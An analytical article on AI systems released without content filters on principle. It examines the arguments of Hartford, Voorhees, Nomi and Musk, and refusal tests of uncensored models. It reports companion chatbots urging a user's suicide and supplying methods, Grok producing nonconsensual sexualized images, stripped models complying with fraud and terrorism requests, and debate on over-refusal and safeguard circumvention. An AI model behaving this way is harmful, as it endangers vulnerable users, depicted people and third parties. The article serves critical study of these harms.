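# AI systems released without content restrictions on principle, and what happened to their users

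## What unfiltered AI systems are and who offers them

An unfiltered AI system is a chatbot, image generator or similar product whose maker offers it with few or no content restrictions and says it does so on principle. A content restriction, or filter, is anything that stops or changes a system's answer because of its subject. The best-known commercial chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, have many. A smaller group of companies and open-source developers objects to these restrictions. They believe users should decide what to ask and be responsible for what they do with the answers. Some give away model files that people can run on their own computers. One of the companies, Venice.ai, reached a valuation of $1 billion in July 2026.

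"Unfiltered" is a relative term. Restrictions sit in several places at once, and most of these developers have dropped some and kept others.

### Where the restrictions sit

The deepest restriction is trained into the model itself. Developers turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it on sample questions and answers. Eric Hartford, who makes models that rarely refuse, explains in *Uncensored Models* that if some of the sample answers decline a request, the model learns when to refuse and how to word it. Many open models were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they also learned OpenAI's refusals.

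xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, does this training deliberately. According to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI first trains the model on worked examples of reasoning about the company's refusal policy, then uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on both harmless and harmful requests. The harmless requests help prevent over-refusal, which means refusing requests that would have hurt nobody.

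The company running a service also places standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation. These can add restrictions to a model or loosen the ones it has. In an automated audit of Grok 4.20, the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of the scenarios in which it acted as an agent, and in 32% when the audit overrode the system prompt. xAI described this as a side effect of the model becoming better at following instructions, including bad ones.

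Classifiers are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists input filters for bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). These layers usually overlap. Google Cloud tells customers of its image generator that the model may refuse an unsafe prompt, or the service may block the prompt or the result.

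Account rules, such as terms of use, minimum ages and bans, apply to people rather than answers. Enforcing them requires some monitoring, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. The last layer is crisis response, which is what a system does when a user shows signs of suicide risk, such as showing a helpline. Unlike the other layers, it can add something without withholding anything, so a company could answer every question and still have a good crisis response.

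A developer's role determines which of these layers it controls. A publisher releases a model's weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A model released this way is called an open-weight model, and a model that someone has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses is called an uncensored model. After someone downloads the weights, the publisher cannot read their conversations, ban their account or show them a helpline, so trained refusal is the only layer the publisher controls. An operator runs a model as a service for others and can add back every layer the publisher left out, but if the operator also omits a layer, no one else provides it. Hartford argues for uncensored models on people's own machines, and he thinks popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions.

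### Who offers them

Hartford's Dolphin models are the clearest example of a publisher removing the one layer it has. His group, once called Cognitive Computations and now Quixi AI, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values. On its page for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, a small model built on Meta's Llama, the group tells whoever runs the model to write the instructions and set the guidelines, and makes the user responsible for the output. That version was downloaded 92,782 times in a month. A grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the first Dolphin possible, though the project looks volunteer-run. A separate organisation, also named Dolphin, now publishes the models and runs a web chat, which makes it an operator too.

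Nous Research, a startup that raised $65 million in 2025 in a round led by the investment firm Paradigm, also fills both roles. It offers its Hermes 4 models as free downloads and through its own chat service, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*. The company advertises the models as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". "Neutrally aligned" means roughly that the user's values should steer the model instead of the company's.

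*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RefusalBench, Nous's own test of 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Nous used Claude Sonnet 4, another company's model, to judge whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm), where Nous wanted models to refuse and refusals raise the score. The largest Hermes 4 was the most permissive model in the comparison, scoring 57.1 when it reasoned step by step, but it was still far from answering everything. Without that reasoning it scored 43.2, compared with 51.3 for Grok 4 and 17.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

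Dolphin goes further, reporting in a table on one of its model pages that its own Trinity Nano model answers 100% of questions and a mid-sized Hermes 4 answers 59.5%. The Hermes figure is identical to that model's RefusalBench score, which counts some refusals as successes, so the figures may not simply be the percentage of questions answered. The gap is wide enough that Dolphin's model probably does answer more.

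Venice.ai mainly runs other people's models. Axios reported that Erik Voorhees, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched it in 2024 on an open model from Nous, complaining of "paternalistic censorship" in the leading apps. It then had six employees and, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice*, one investor, Voorhees. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reported about 45 staff, more than 200 models and 3.5 million registered users. Venice still has ties to model publishers such as Dolphin, which maintains a model called Venice-Role-Play-Uncensored.

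Venice keeps more restrictions than its pitch suggests:

- Its image service for developers blurs adult pictures by default. Venice's *Gerar imagens (API compatível com OpenAI)*, a page of its technical documentation, explains that a developer can switch the blurring off without a paid subscription, and also shows that Venice can ban accounts.
- In the consumer app, a help page by Jack, *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*, reserves the equivalent switch for paying users.
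- Outside video models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo arrive with their makers' rules intact, which Venice cannot lift, as Jack tells customers in *Why are my videos being blocked?*
- Parents can lock a safe mode behind a PIN, a feature that Venice (2025) announced in February of that year.

Two anonymous customer complaints describe restrictions on Venice. *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only* reports that a model tuned for adult content blocked any picture it classified as including a child, and sometimes blocked adults by mistake. *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt* objects that standing instructions against violence and sexual content involving minors stayed in force after the user had supposedly removed them. Each is a single unverified report, but both users were annoyed to find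 restrictions, so they had no obvious reason to invent them. The minimum age for users is less well enforced. AirDroid quotes terms that set it at 13, but found no technical check. AirDroid sells parental-control software, so it has an interest in raising alarm.

Nomi, from the startup Glimpse AI, is a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Its founder, Alex Cardinell, told Digital Trends that the company trained its own model in-house, so no outside publisher helps decide what the app will answer. Nomi is small, with a little over 100,000 downloads on Google's app store in 2025. Its company makes the most direct statement of principle of any covered here. *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025), published in The Conversation, quotes the company as saying that AI can live up to its potential only if it remains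 "unfiltered and uncensored". Yet when the app gave the article's author instructions for violence and suicide, the company responded by claiming to have restrictions. It said that such output did not reflect the app's intended behavior, that it was strengthening the app's defenses, and that the app was for adults only.

Grok is by far the largest system in this group and the hardest to classify. Its developer, xAI, has belonged to Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXSI (*Terms of Service*, 2026). The company's stated mission is "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI" (xAI, 2026), which does not commit it to answering every request. xAI (2025) describes a "basic refusal policy" under which its public models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes risking severe harm to others. The company reports that Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of several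 thousand prompts that broke its rules, and with 1 to 2% when users tried standard tricks to get around the refusals. It did worse as an agent, carrying out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, an outside test.

Those results cover a model that produces text. They don't measure what Grok Imagine, Grok's separate image tool, will draw. *Grok by xAI*, a review by the American child-safety group Common Sense Media, found that the @grok account on the social network X followed looser content policies than the Grok app. A statement about whether Grok has filters therefore needs to specify which product it covers.

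Light moderation alone does not make a service unfiltered in the sense used here. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, lets players who confirm that they are 18 turn off its limits on violent and mature material. According to the game's help page, *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, its filter for sexual content involving minors always stays on. The page contains no argument that AI should be free of restrictions.

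### Principle, selling point or neglect

An AI system may lack a content filter because its developer believes it shouldn't have one, because the lack of a filter helps sell the product, or because nobody got around to building one. Any or all of these reasons can apply to the same company, and its public statements will naturally emphasize the first.

Some providers leave out content restrictions on principle, while others do so as a selling point. Those acting on principle usually give their reasons, preferably before anything has gone wrong, and tend to hold to them even where there is no money to be made. Hartford gives his models away, explains why, and names a kind of service to which his argument does not apply. A selling point appears in advertising and price lists. LowEndBox quotes Nomi's sales text, which presents "unfiltered conversations" as part of intimate relationships at $13.33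 a month. Grok has had a "spicy" setting for images and a flirtatious avatar that strips on command. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* calls the design deliberately provocative. Customers notice such features. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) takes its title from one of the complaints about Grok to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that Novak obtained under freedom-of-information law.

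Neglect is easiest to recognise when a company's stated principle gives no reason to omit a missing safeguard. Nomi's belief in free expression does not explain why its adults-only app was rated 12 and over on Google's store, or why users could get in with a false birth date and a throwaway email address. Similarly, xAI's principle of truth-seeking is no reason for Grok to leave out a helpline. xAI listed self-harm among its input filters in November 2025, but two months later Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reported that Grok did not direct users to help except after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Both can be true, since a filter that catches a blunt request may well miss a person in distress.

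Whether safeguards are weak by design or through neglect matters legally. Virginia and Oregon have sued Musk's companies, alleging that inadequate safeguards let users make sexualized images of people without their consent. Outlook India's headline, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026), reflects the further allegation that the weakness was intended.

### Who can be affected, and what to compare

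Most arguments about filters focus on the user, an adult who chose the product and, at least on paper, accepted its terms. The depicted person is someone whose likeness appears in a generated image. This person agreed to nothing and may never have opened the app. Third parties are everyone else a system's output can reach, such as the target of an attack that a chatbot helped to plan. The user's consent does not cover depicted people or third parties.

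A report of harm to users of an unfiltered system does not show that the missing filter caused it. Two of the best-known companion-app cases involved Character.AI and Replika, which both have some filters and safeguards, according to The Conversation. That does not establish which ones were running at the time. Sewell Seltzer III, an American teenager, had talked about suicide with a Character.AI chatbot before he took his own life. Jaswant Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, having planned the attack with a chatbot he had created on Replika.

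Harm on a system that did have content restrictions is a useful comparison because it helps separate possible explanations. The cause may be something that filtered and unfiltered companions share, such as months of intimate talk with a machine built to keep the conversation going. If so, removing filters adds little to the danger. Or the service may have had the wrong safeguard, such as a block on sexual content but no crisis response, or had the right one and it failed. In that case, the harm is not evidence against filters that work.

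Ideally, researchers would compare the share of users who come to harm on an unfiltered service with the share among similar users of a filtered one. Incident reports cannot support this comparison because they count only some of the people harmed and omit how many people used the product. People who seek out an unfiltered companion may also differ from other users before they start using it.

Making a sexualized picture of someone without their consent is itself an injury to that person, so a system that refuses to make it prevents the injury unless the user finds another system that will.

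## The arguments for leaving AI unfiltered and the replies

The people behind unfiltered systems disagree about which systems should go without filters. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gives four arguments for leaving open-weight models unfiltered. He excludes popular public chatbots, writing that spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal". Erik Voorhees, who runs the public chatbot Venice.ai, makes no such exception. The company behind Nomi appeals to freedom of expression, and Elon Musk appeals to the standard of an R-rated film.

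### Whose values a model should have

Hartford first argues that no one set of values is correct for every country, or for every faction within a country. Open models inherited their values from ChatGPT, which he thinks follows American popular culture and American law with a liberal slant. Even if one set of values were correct for everyone, he sees no reason why it should be OpenAI's. He concludes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own models.

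Giving people a choice is hard to object to, but the argument calls for many models with different restrictions, not for a model with none. A model built for a conservative religious community would probably refuse more than ChatGPT does. Removing restrictions also involves someone's values. Hartford says he removes bias as well as refusals, and a reader commenting under his essay asked how he could recognize a biased answer without applying a bias of his own.

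Hartford's fourth argument follows from his first. He says that if every group is to add its own values to a model, it must start with one that can already follow instructions but has no values trained into it. That overstates the need, since operators already change how a model behaves through the system prompt. But a system prompt may not override trained refusals, so he has a point about groups whose values conflict with OpenAI's.

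The argument also implies that an uncensored model is a component, and that somebody should add values to it before the public uses it. Hartford accepts this. The download page for one of his earlier models, *dolphin-2.2-70b* on Hugging Face, warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests, and advises anyone who plans to offer it as a service to add an "alignment layer" first. Operators don't have to take this advice, but one who ignores it cannot defend the result with Hartford's fourth argument, which justifies the blank model by the custom values to be added later, because that operator added none.

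Venice puts the question of values in political terms. In his launch essay, quoted by Axios, Voorhees asked whether users of the leading apps were talking to an AI or to a "bias simulator". In an interview, *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds* (Chris, 2025), he compares his project to the separation of church and state. He argues that encryption separated language from the state, Bitcoin separated money from it, and Venice is meant to separate machine intelligence from it. In *The Future of AI*, a conference talk, Venice's chief operating officer, Baker-Taylor (2024), extended the point to companies, arguing that no entity, private or public, should have the power to monopolize truth.

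The comparison with churches helps Venice less than Voorhees suggests. Separating church and state stops a government from imposing a creed but leaves each church free to have its own. By the same reasoning, a company may restrict its own chatbot so long as people can use another. The worry about monopoly is more serious, because a few companies run the chatbots that most people use. But the remedy for monopoly is competition, and Venice could still compete with those companies if it kept some filters.

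When Chris asked about unchecked misinformation, Voorhees replied, "checked by whom?" He said truth comes out of the free competition of ideas. Much of that competition is missing from a private chat, where a single system supplies all the answers. The user can check other sources, but no one else sees a false claim or corrects it.

Groups that don't sell AI offer better support for the worry about who decides. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, makes the strongest case. Hundreds of millions of people now use a handful of chatbots to research, write and argue. If those chatbots refuse lawful topics or favor certain viewpoints, they can narrow what the public regards as open to debate without any announcement. None of the eight developers it studied meaningfully disclosed the data behind its model, and none disclosed the detailed criteria used in training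 to separate helpful answers from harmful ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell a safety measure from a political preference or an accident.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found a related problem. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* says that if a model refuses to criticize a government, every product built on it may refuse too. The companies using the model may not notice, and the restriction may reflect one government's efforts to silence its critics.

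Neither group concludes that developers should drop their filters. The Future of Free Speech calls safeguards "both natural and necessary" and asks whether they are clear and proportionate. It also found that outright refusals on controversial but lawful subjects had become rare by 2025. This weakens the complaint against most current chatbots, though not against Alibaba's Qwen.

Its results for Grok 4 show that willingness to answer is different from letting users decide, because Grok's users get more answers but know less about who shaped them. Grok 4 ranked first of eight models for "free-speech culture" and got full marks for answering contentious prompts. But xAI scored 0 out of 8 on the questions about how the developer trained and evaluated the model, while OpenAI scored 5.

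### Fiction, curiosity and other blocked work

Hartford's second argument is that some users need a model that won't turn them away. Novelists write about murderers and torturers, adults use chatbots for erotic role-play, and some people want to know how a bomb works, which is very different from building one. Hartford points out that all of this is legal, and that models trained to refuse will often not help with it.

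He is right that over-refusal happens, but he has shown only that some restrictions block the wrong requests. A developer can respond by narrowing those restrictions. For example, AI Dungeon has only one filter that adults can't turn off, and a writer of grim fantasy can work there without trouble.

Fiction also seldom needs everything an unfiltered system will supply. A thriller can include a character who builds a bomb without giving the reader working directions. Nomi was in role-play mode when it gave The Conversation's contributor instructions for violence. The story was invented, but he could have used the instructions outside it.

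Curiosity is the harder case because a model usually can't distinguish a curious person from one planning harm, so it must treat them alike. Refusing denies many harmless people an answer they could perhaps find in a library, but answering may help a rare dangerous person hurt others who had no say in the matter.

Hartford defends a curious person's right to an answer, but he also thinks a public web service should withhold it. These views are consistent if effort is what matters, because downloading and running a model takes more effort than opening a web page, and fewer people do it. But that difference can disappear, and the page for one of his own earlier models now links to Dolphin's web chat.

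### The owner's machine

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes. His toaster toasts when he wants and his car drives where he wants. He considers a model running on his computer to be his property too, so he thinks it should answer his questions without arguing.

This is the best of the four arguments when the model runs on a private computer. Enforcing a filter there would require a computer that overrides its owner's commands or sends reports about him, and many people who like filters on ChatGPT would object to that. Cognitive Computations, Hartford's group, complains on its Dolphin 3.0 page that commercial providers change or retire models without warning, apply the same values to every customer and can see every query. Running a downloaded model at home avoids all three problems.

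The ownership argument is much weaker when the owner's actions affect other people. A car owner still has to obey the speed limit. A teenager who makes a sexualized picture of a classmate on his own laptop is using her likeness as well as his own property. Hartford tells users that they are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output, so he would hold the teenager responsible. That may not help the girl much if she never finds out who made the picture.

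The argument is even weaker when the model runs on somebody else's computer, as it does for Venice customers, who own neither the model nor the machine. Voorhees told Chris that the chat history stays in the customer's browser and that each request travels through an encrypted proxy to outside computing providers, which purge it after answering. Venice knows the customer's email and internet address but, he says, not the conversation.

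That gives customers some of the privacy they would have at home, provided Venice and its suppliers do what Voorhees says they do. But Venice controls which models customers can use. Voorhees says it rejects some because they do badly in its tests for censorship. Venice can also withdraw a model that customers rely on, which is one of Cognitive Computations' objections to commercial providers.

Customers come closest to ownership through Venice's VVV token, a cryptocurrency. Someone who locks up 1% of the tokens gets 1% of the capacity that Venice offers to developers, for as long as the tokens stay locked. This gives them a right to use Venice's computers, but Venice still decides what runs on them.

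If owners set the rules, then the operator sets them on a hosted service. Cognitive Computations likewise promises control to the "system owner", which on a hosted service is the company rather than the user. Ownership would entitle Venice to run an unfiltered service and OpenAI to run a filtered one, and it gives customers of either no grounds for complaint. A hosted service that claims a duty to leave its users unrestricted needs a different argument.

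### Speech without a victim

When Chris asked how Venice balanced free speech with ethical use, Voorhees said there was no balance to find. He argued that an act is unethical only if it has a victim, and that speech between a person and a machine, however distasteful, has no victim and so cannot be unethical.

When Chris asked about harmful content, Voorhees gave a second argument, that creating something is not harmful in itself. He argued that a bad actor might later do harm with it, but that this no more justifies limiting speech with a machine than limiting speech with a pencil. He said he didn't care to address people who put safety ahead of free speech, and he named no subject or type of user that he would treat differently. His company is less absolute than he is, since it has image blurring and a safe mode.

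An unfiltered chatbot can harm the person using it. Guo (2025), in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, reported on Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who likes to test chatbots' limits. After five months of conversation, his Nomi companion told him to kill himself and explained how. Nowatzki was never at risk, but someone who was could have been seriously harmed in a conversation with no other person involved. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at the MIT Media Lab, told Guo that such an exchange could be "the nudge" for someone already suffering from depression.

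A defender can answer that adults are entitled to take risks with their own minds. The best version of this reply comes from the American free-speech group FIRE, whose *The case for treating adults as adults* responds to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused adult users delusions and emotional trauma. In one reported case, a man came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and later took his own life. FIRE accepts that words can harm adults but argues that adulthood includes the freedom to be wrong. If courts made developers liable whenever a vulnerable person came to harm, developers would have to treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch, and novelists, philosophers and people in mourning would find it harder to have a frank conversation.

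This is a good argument against a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide, but a poor one against a chatbot that shows a helpline, because the user can ignore the number and carry on talking. It also depends on the user being an adult with ordinary judgment. A false birth date was enough to get into Nomi, and a person in a suicidal crisis may not be able to weigh advice as they normally would. FIRE is objecting to government restrictions, so a company that chooses to keep some safeguards does not reduce the freedom FIRE is defending.

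An image of a real person can have a victim too, often an adult whose own choices ought to count. On X, users could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the picture underneath. DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that she got a notification for each picture, so she experienced every one as a new act of harassment.

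Voorhees might say that the harm came from posting the picture, not from making it. On X the distinction hardly mattered, because Grok made the picture and published it in one step. It matters more when a user makes a sexualized image of someone he knows and shows it to nobody. Some defenders will think this no worse than a fantasy, but unlike a fantasy, the image is a file that may leak, and the woman in it cannot object to something she doesn't know exists.

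Voorhees's comparison of a chatbot to a pencil is meant to address the remaining victims, the people whom a user goes on to attack. The strength of the comparison depends on how much more a chatbot contributes than a pencil does.

### Knives, pencils and pens

Nearly everyone who defends unfiltered AI compares it to a tool. Hartford mentions a knife, a car and a lighter. Cognitive Computations adds guns, fire and the internet, and calls the user the "creator and originator" of whatever Dolphin produces. In January 2026, the X user DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen for writing something bad. Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to BestMediaInfo.

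The argument is that a tool does only what its user decides, and the user is responsible for the result. Since an AI system is a tool, the argument goes, its user is responsible for what it produces, and its maker has no need to restrict it.

Even if users are responsible for the harm they do with an AI system, it doesn't follow that developers should leave it unfiltered. Courts hold reckless drivers responsible for their crashes, but carmakers still have to fit brakes and seat belts.

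The premise that an AI system does only what its user decides is also doubtful. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, describes the decisions a company makes before a picture appears. The company chooses the training data and writes the system prompt. It may rewrite the user's request before the model gets it, without telling the user. It can also check the finished picture with image-recognition software and decide whether to show it.

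In Grok's published system prompt, xAI instructed the model that "teenage" or "girl" in an image request did not necessarily mean underage. Grok also labeled some pictures as explicit and made users click to see them. xAI therefore had a way to detect such pictures, though an imperfect one, and chose to label them when it could have blocked them. X then published the images, which Photoshop doesn't do. Salvaggio concludes that Musk's company shares responsibility for the images with the users who asked for them.

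Musk's own defense of Grok is also inconsistent with comparing it to a pen. Deepfake Watch reports that on 14 January he said Grok refuses illegal requests, which a pen cannot do, and blamed any failures on "adversarial hacking" of its prompts. If xAI says Grok can recognize an illegal request, people can reasonably ask how often it does.

Salvaggio's criticism applies less to a downloaded model, because the person who runs it can write the system prompt and see exactly what goes in, and no social network publishes the output. But the developer still trained the model, and training can make it quite unlike a knife. Hugging Face's page for the earlier Dolphin says the model's training in conversation and empathy lets it give personal advice and "care about your feelings". The same page makes the user responsible for any content.

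The comparison with a pencil is weakest for companion apps, which can encourage their users. Nowatzki tried Nomi again with a new companion, left on its default settings, and switched on a feature that lets it write first. Nomi said on its blog that the feature gave chatbots "more agency to act" while the user was away. The next day, Guo reports, Nowatzki found two messages urging him to go through with his suicide. He had turned the feature on and told the companion about suicidal thoughts, but he had not asked for the messages.

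FIRE makes the tool analogy more carefully. It compares AI to the printing press and the telegraph, and stresses that a person decides what to ask, which answers to keep and what to share. That is a fair description of someone using a chatbot to draft a speech, but it fits someone confiding in an AI companion much less well, because the reply affects that person directly and leaves them nothing to edit or publish.

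### Word blocks and people in distress

The Conversation quotes the company behind Nomi as saying the app is "built on freedom of expression". The company doesn't make clear whose expression it means. When Nowatzki reported his first companion, a support specialist told him the company did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts", which suggests it meant the chatbot's expression.

Nowatzki replied that these bots have no thoughts or feelings and that there is nothing wrong with censoring them. Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California who has worked on empathetic chatbots, told Guo that ascribing a "self" to a model is irresponsible.

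The First Amendment argument is stronger when it starts from the listener's rights. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, argues that people have a right to encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever produced the text. This avoids the odd claim that a chatbot has a right to speak. It is still a weak defense of Nomi, because a listener's right to hear an idea doesn't justify a companion chatbot urging him to act on it.

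Nomi's practical argument is stronger. An unnamed representative wrote to Guo that "simple word blocks" and a blanket refusal to discuss sensitive topics have severe consequences of their own, and that Nomi's approach was to keep teaching the AI to listen and to care about the user. A lonely person who mentions suicide and finds the conversation shut down may indeed feel rejected when they most need support. The company told The Conversation that multiple users credit Nomi with saving their lives. There is no reason to dismiss these accounts, though they can't show how often the opposite happens.

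The company has shown that one crude safeguard can do damage, but there are several others. In his complaint, Nowatzki asked for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least for the number of the American crisis line to appear with each reply. Nomi's objection applies to the hard stop but not to the phone number, which would have let the conversation continue. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who is suing Character.AI over a teenager's death, told Guo that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails.

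Nomi's method also failed by the company's own standard, because a chatbot that had learned to care about its user would not encourage his suicide. The company blamed people who manipulate the app. Manipulation partly explains Nowatzki's first conversation, which he had steered through a deliberately absurd plot involving a love triangle and a shooting. It explains his second conversation less well, because he invented no such story. He talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, as a suicidal user would, and the companion recommended methods within six messages.

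### The standard of an R-rated film

Musk's argument differs from the others because it includes an upper limit. In a post on 14 January 2026, reproduced in Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), he wrote that with its adult setting on, Grok should allow as much upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones", as an R-rated film does. In the United States, viewers under 17 need an adult with them to see an R-rated film. Musk called this the de facto standard in America and said that it would vary with the law elsewhere. In March, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*, he said that Grok Imagine allows whatever an R-rated movie allows.

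The reasoning seems to be that an image generator may produce such scenes because Americans already accept them in the cinema, and a generated picture is no worse than the same picture in a film. This is persuasive for pictures of invented adults, offered to adults. It also supports a content restriction, though a loose one, and it takes America as its reference point, which is part of what Hartford objected to in ChatGPT.

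But film raters judge what the audience sees and take for granted how the scene was made. Adults act in films under contract and know what they are being filmed for, whereas Grok's users could upload a photograph of anyone. A picture that might be acceptable in a film because the actress agreed to it could be abuse on X if the woman shown did not. Musk's January wording handles this by excluding real people, but his March wording omits that exclusion, and without it the film standard does not protect the people depicted.

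Popular AI reports that in November 2026, X's safety team said explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that the users responsible had deliberately got around its safeguards. That position contradicts Voorhees's claim that creating content is never harmful in itself.

### What the word "censorship" covers

Voorhees calls the filters on leading apps censorship, and Nomi's support specialist used the same word about a suicide safeguard. Musk described calls to restrain Grok's image tool as an effort to "suppress free speech". The strongest reply comes from DiResta and Szóka, who write that the word "censorship" conflates a factual claim that somebody suppressed speech, a legal claim that the suppression broke American law, and a moral claim that it violated the values behind free speech.

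Someone who calls an AI filter censorship may be making a factual, legal or moral claim. Suppose xAI stops Grok from undressing strangers in pictures. The factual claim is true, since users can no longer make certain pictures. The legal claim, that the filter violates the First Amendment, is false if xAI acted by choice, because the amendment restrains governments, not companies. The moral claim is the one that matters, and calling the filter censorship doesn't prove it. Someone would have to explain why the values behind free speech require a company to make those pictures. DiResta and Szóka accuse Musk and his allies of switching between the claims to avoid giving that explanation.

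Szóka is the president of TechFreedom, which makes him an unlikely opponent of free speech for AI. He and DiResta oppose banning image generators. They also warn that heavily penalizing a company for every abusive picture it misses would push it to remove lawful material.

Their criticism is fairer to Musk and Nomi than to Hartford, who does argue the moral claim when he writes about novelists and about cultures other than America's. It also doesn't answer the best defense, which is that a private company's filter can damage free expression even though it breaks no law. The Future of Free Speech proposes a test for when a filter does so, based on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that the group admits doesn't bind companies. Under this test, a restriction should be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate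 to that aim. The group is writing about general-purpose chatbots, and accepts that strict controls often make sense for something like a customer-service bot.

A block on sexualized pictures of real people who haven't consented does well on this test because it protects identifiable people from a specific harm and still lets users make pictures of anyone they invent. A ban on any mention of suicide does badly because it silences many people who need to talk, and showing them a helpline number would interfere far less. Rules against "hate speech" or "disinformation" often do badly too. The Future of Free Speech found that the developers it studied generally worded such rules vaguely and seldom tied them to a clear purpose.

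## Tests of what unfiltered systems answer and what filters wrongly block

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by giving filtered and unfiltered systems the same requests and recording which requests each system answers. Most of these tests use harmful requests and count an answer as a failure, while a few use harmless requests and count a refusal as a failure. A system can do badly on both kinds of test if it answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones.

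### Uncensored models and ordinary ones

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 uncensored models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests that he classed as unsafe. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. These figures supersede the 74.1% and 18.8% in the preprint, posted a month earlier. In January 2026, the journal printed a two-page notice about the article (Sokhansanj, 2026), but the library record doesn't show what the notice changed.

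All the models could run on high-end consumer hardware. They came from the main open-weight families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and one was an older model from Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations. Size had no consistent effect on compliance. Some uncensored models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a user doesn't need an especially powerful computer to run one that complies.

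DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them. Nearly all were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, counting a partial answer as compliance. GPT-5 and Sokhansanj agreed on whether a model had complied in 99.7% of 300 sampled answers, but Sokhansanj was the only person whose judgment was compared with GPT-5's, and had also chosen the requests.

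A small DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of the requests raised the average for the five unmodified models. The other four averaged about 14%. Removing refusals had the clearest effect on requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. Unmodified models complied with almost none of these, while uncensored models complied with more than 75%.

The overall 80% is harder to interpret because the requests labeled "unsafe" varied widely. More than a dozen came from Chinese regulations, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty and another for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. A model that wrote the poem counted as complying with an unsafe request, although many people outside China would say that refusing was the mistake. The 80% therefore measures compliance, only some of which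 was dangerous.

Uncensored models also refused or botched about a fifth of the requests, and they complied least when asked for biased material. Publishers can report much lower refusal rates. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, cites a 2.2% refusal rate that Venice.ai reported for a Dolphin model it had commissioned. Venice tested a different model, so its figure doesn't contradict Sokhansanj's.

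A test of whether models would help terrorists gave a similar result. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism graded almost 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two of the models, open-weight systems stripped of their safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the material, so checking only the opening words would have scored those answers as safe.

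The models that kept their safety training varied widely. Anthropic's Claude and Abu Dhabi's open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the stripped models. A publisher that releases a model's weights can evidently still train the model to refuse well, at least until someone alters it. The models also refused unevenly across topics, rejecting about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about getting firearms.

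The testers also asked for the same material with different stated purposes. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Tech Against Terrorism treats the increase as a weakness, and anyone can indeed claim to be a researcher. But a real researcher would object that most requests still failed. The test can't show which view is right, because it didn't include requests that an expert had judged harmless.

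The testers also ran equivalent web searches and graded how much the systems' answers added, according to an account published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker more than a search did. This comparison is a better measure than compliance alone, and the result weakens the common defense that a chatbot only repeats what is already public. The testers asked each question once, in English, so a persistent user might well have gotten more.

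### Companion apps, Grok and restricted chatbots

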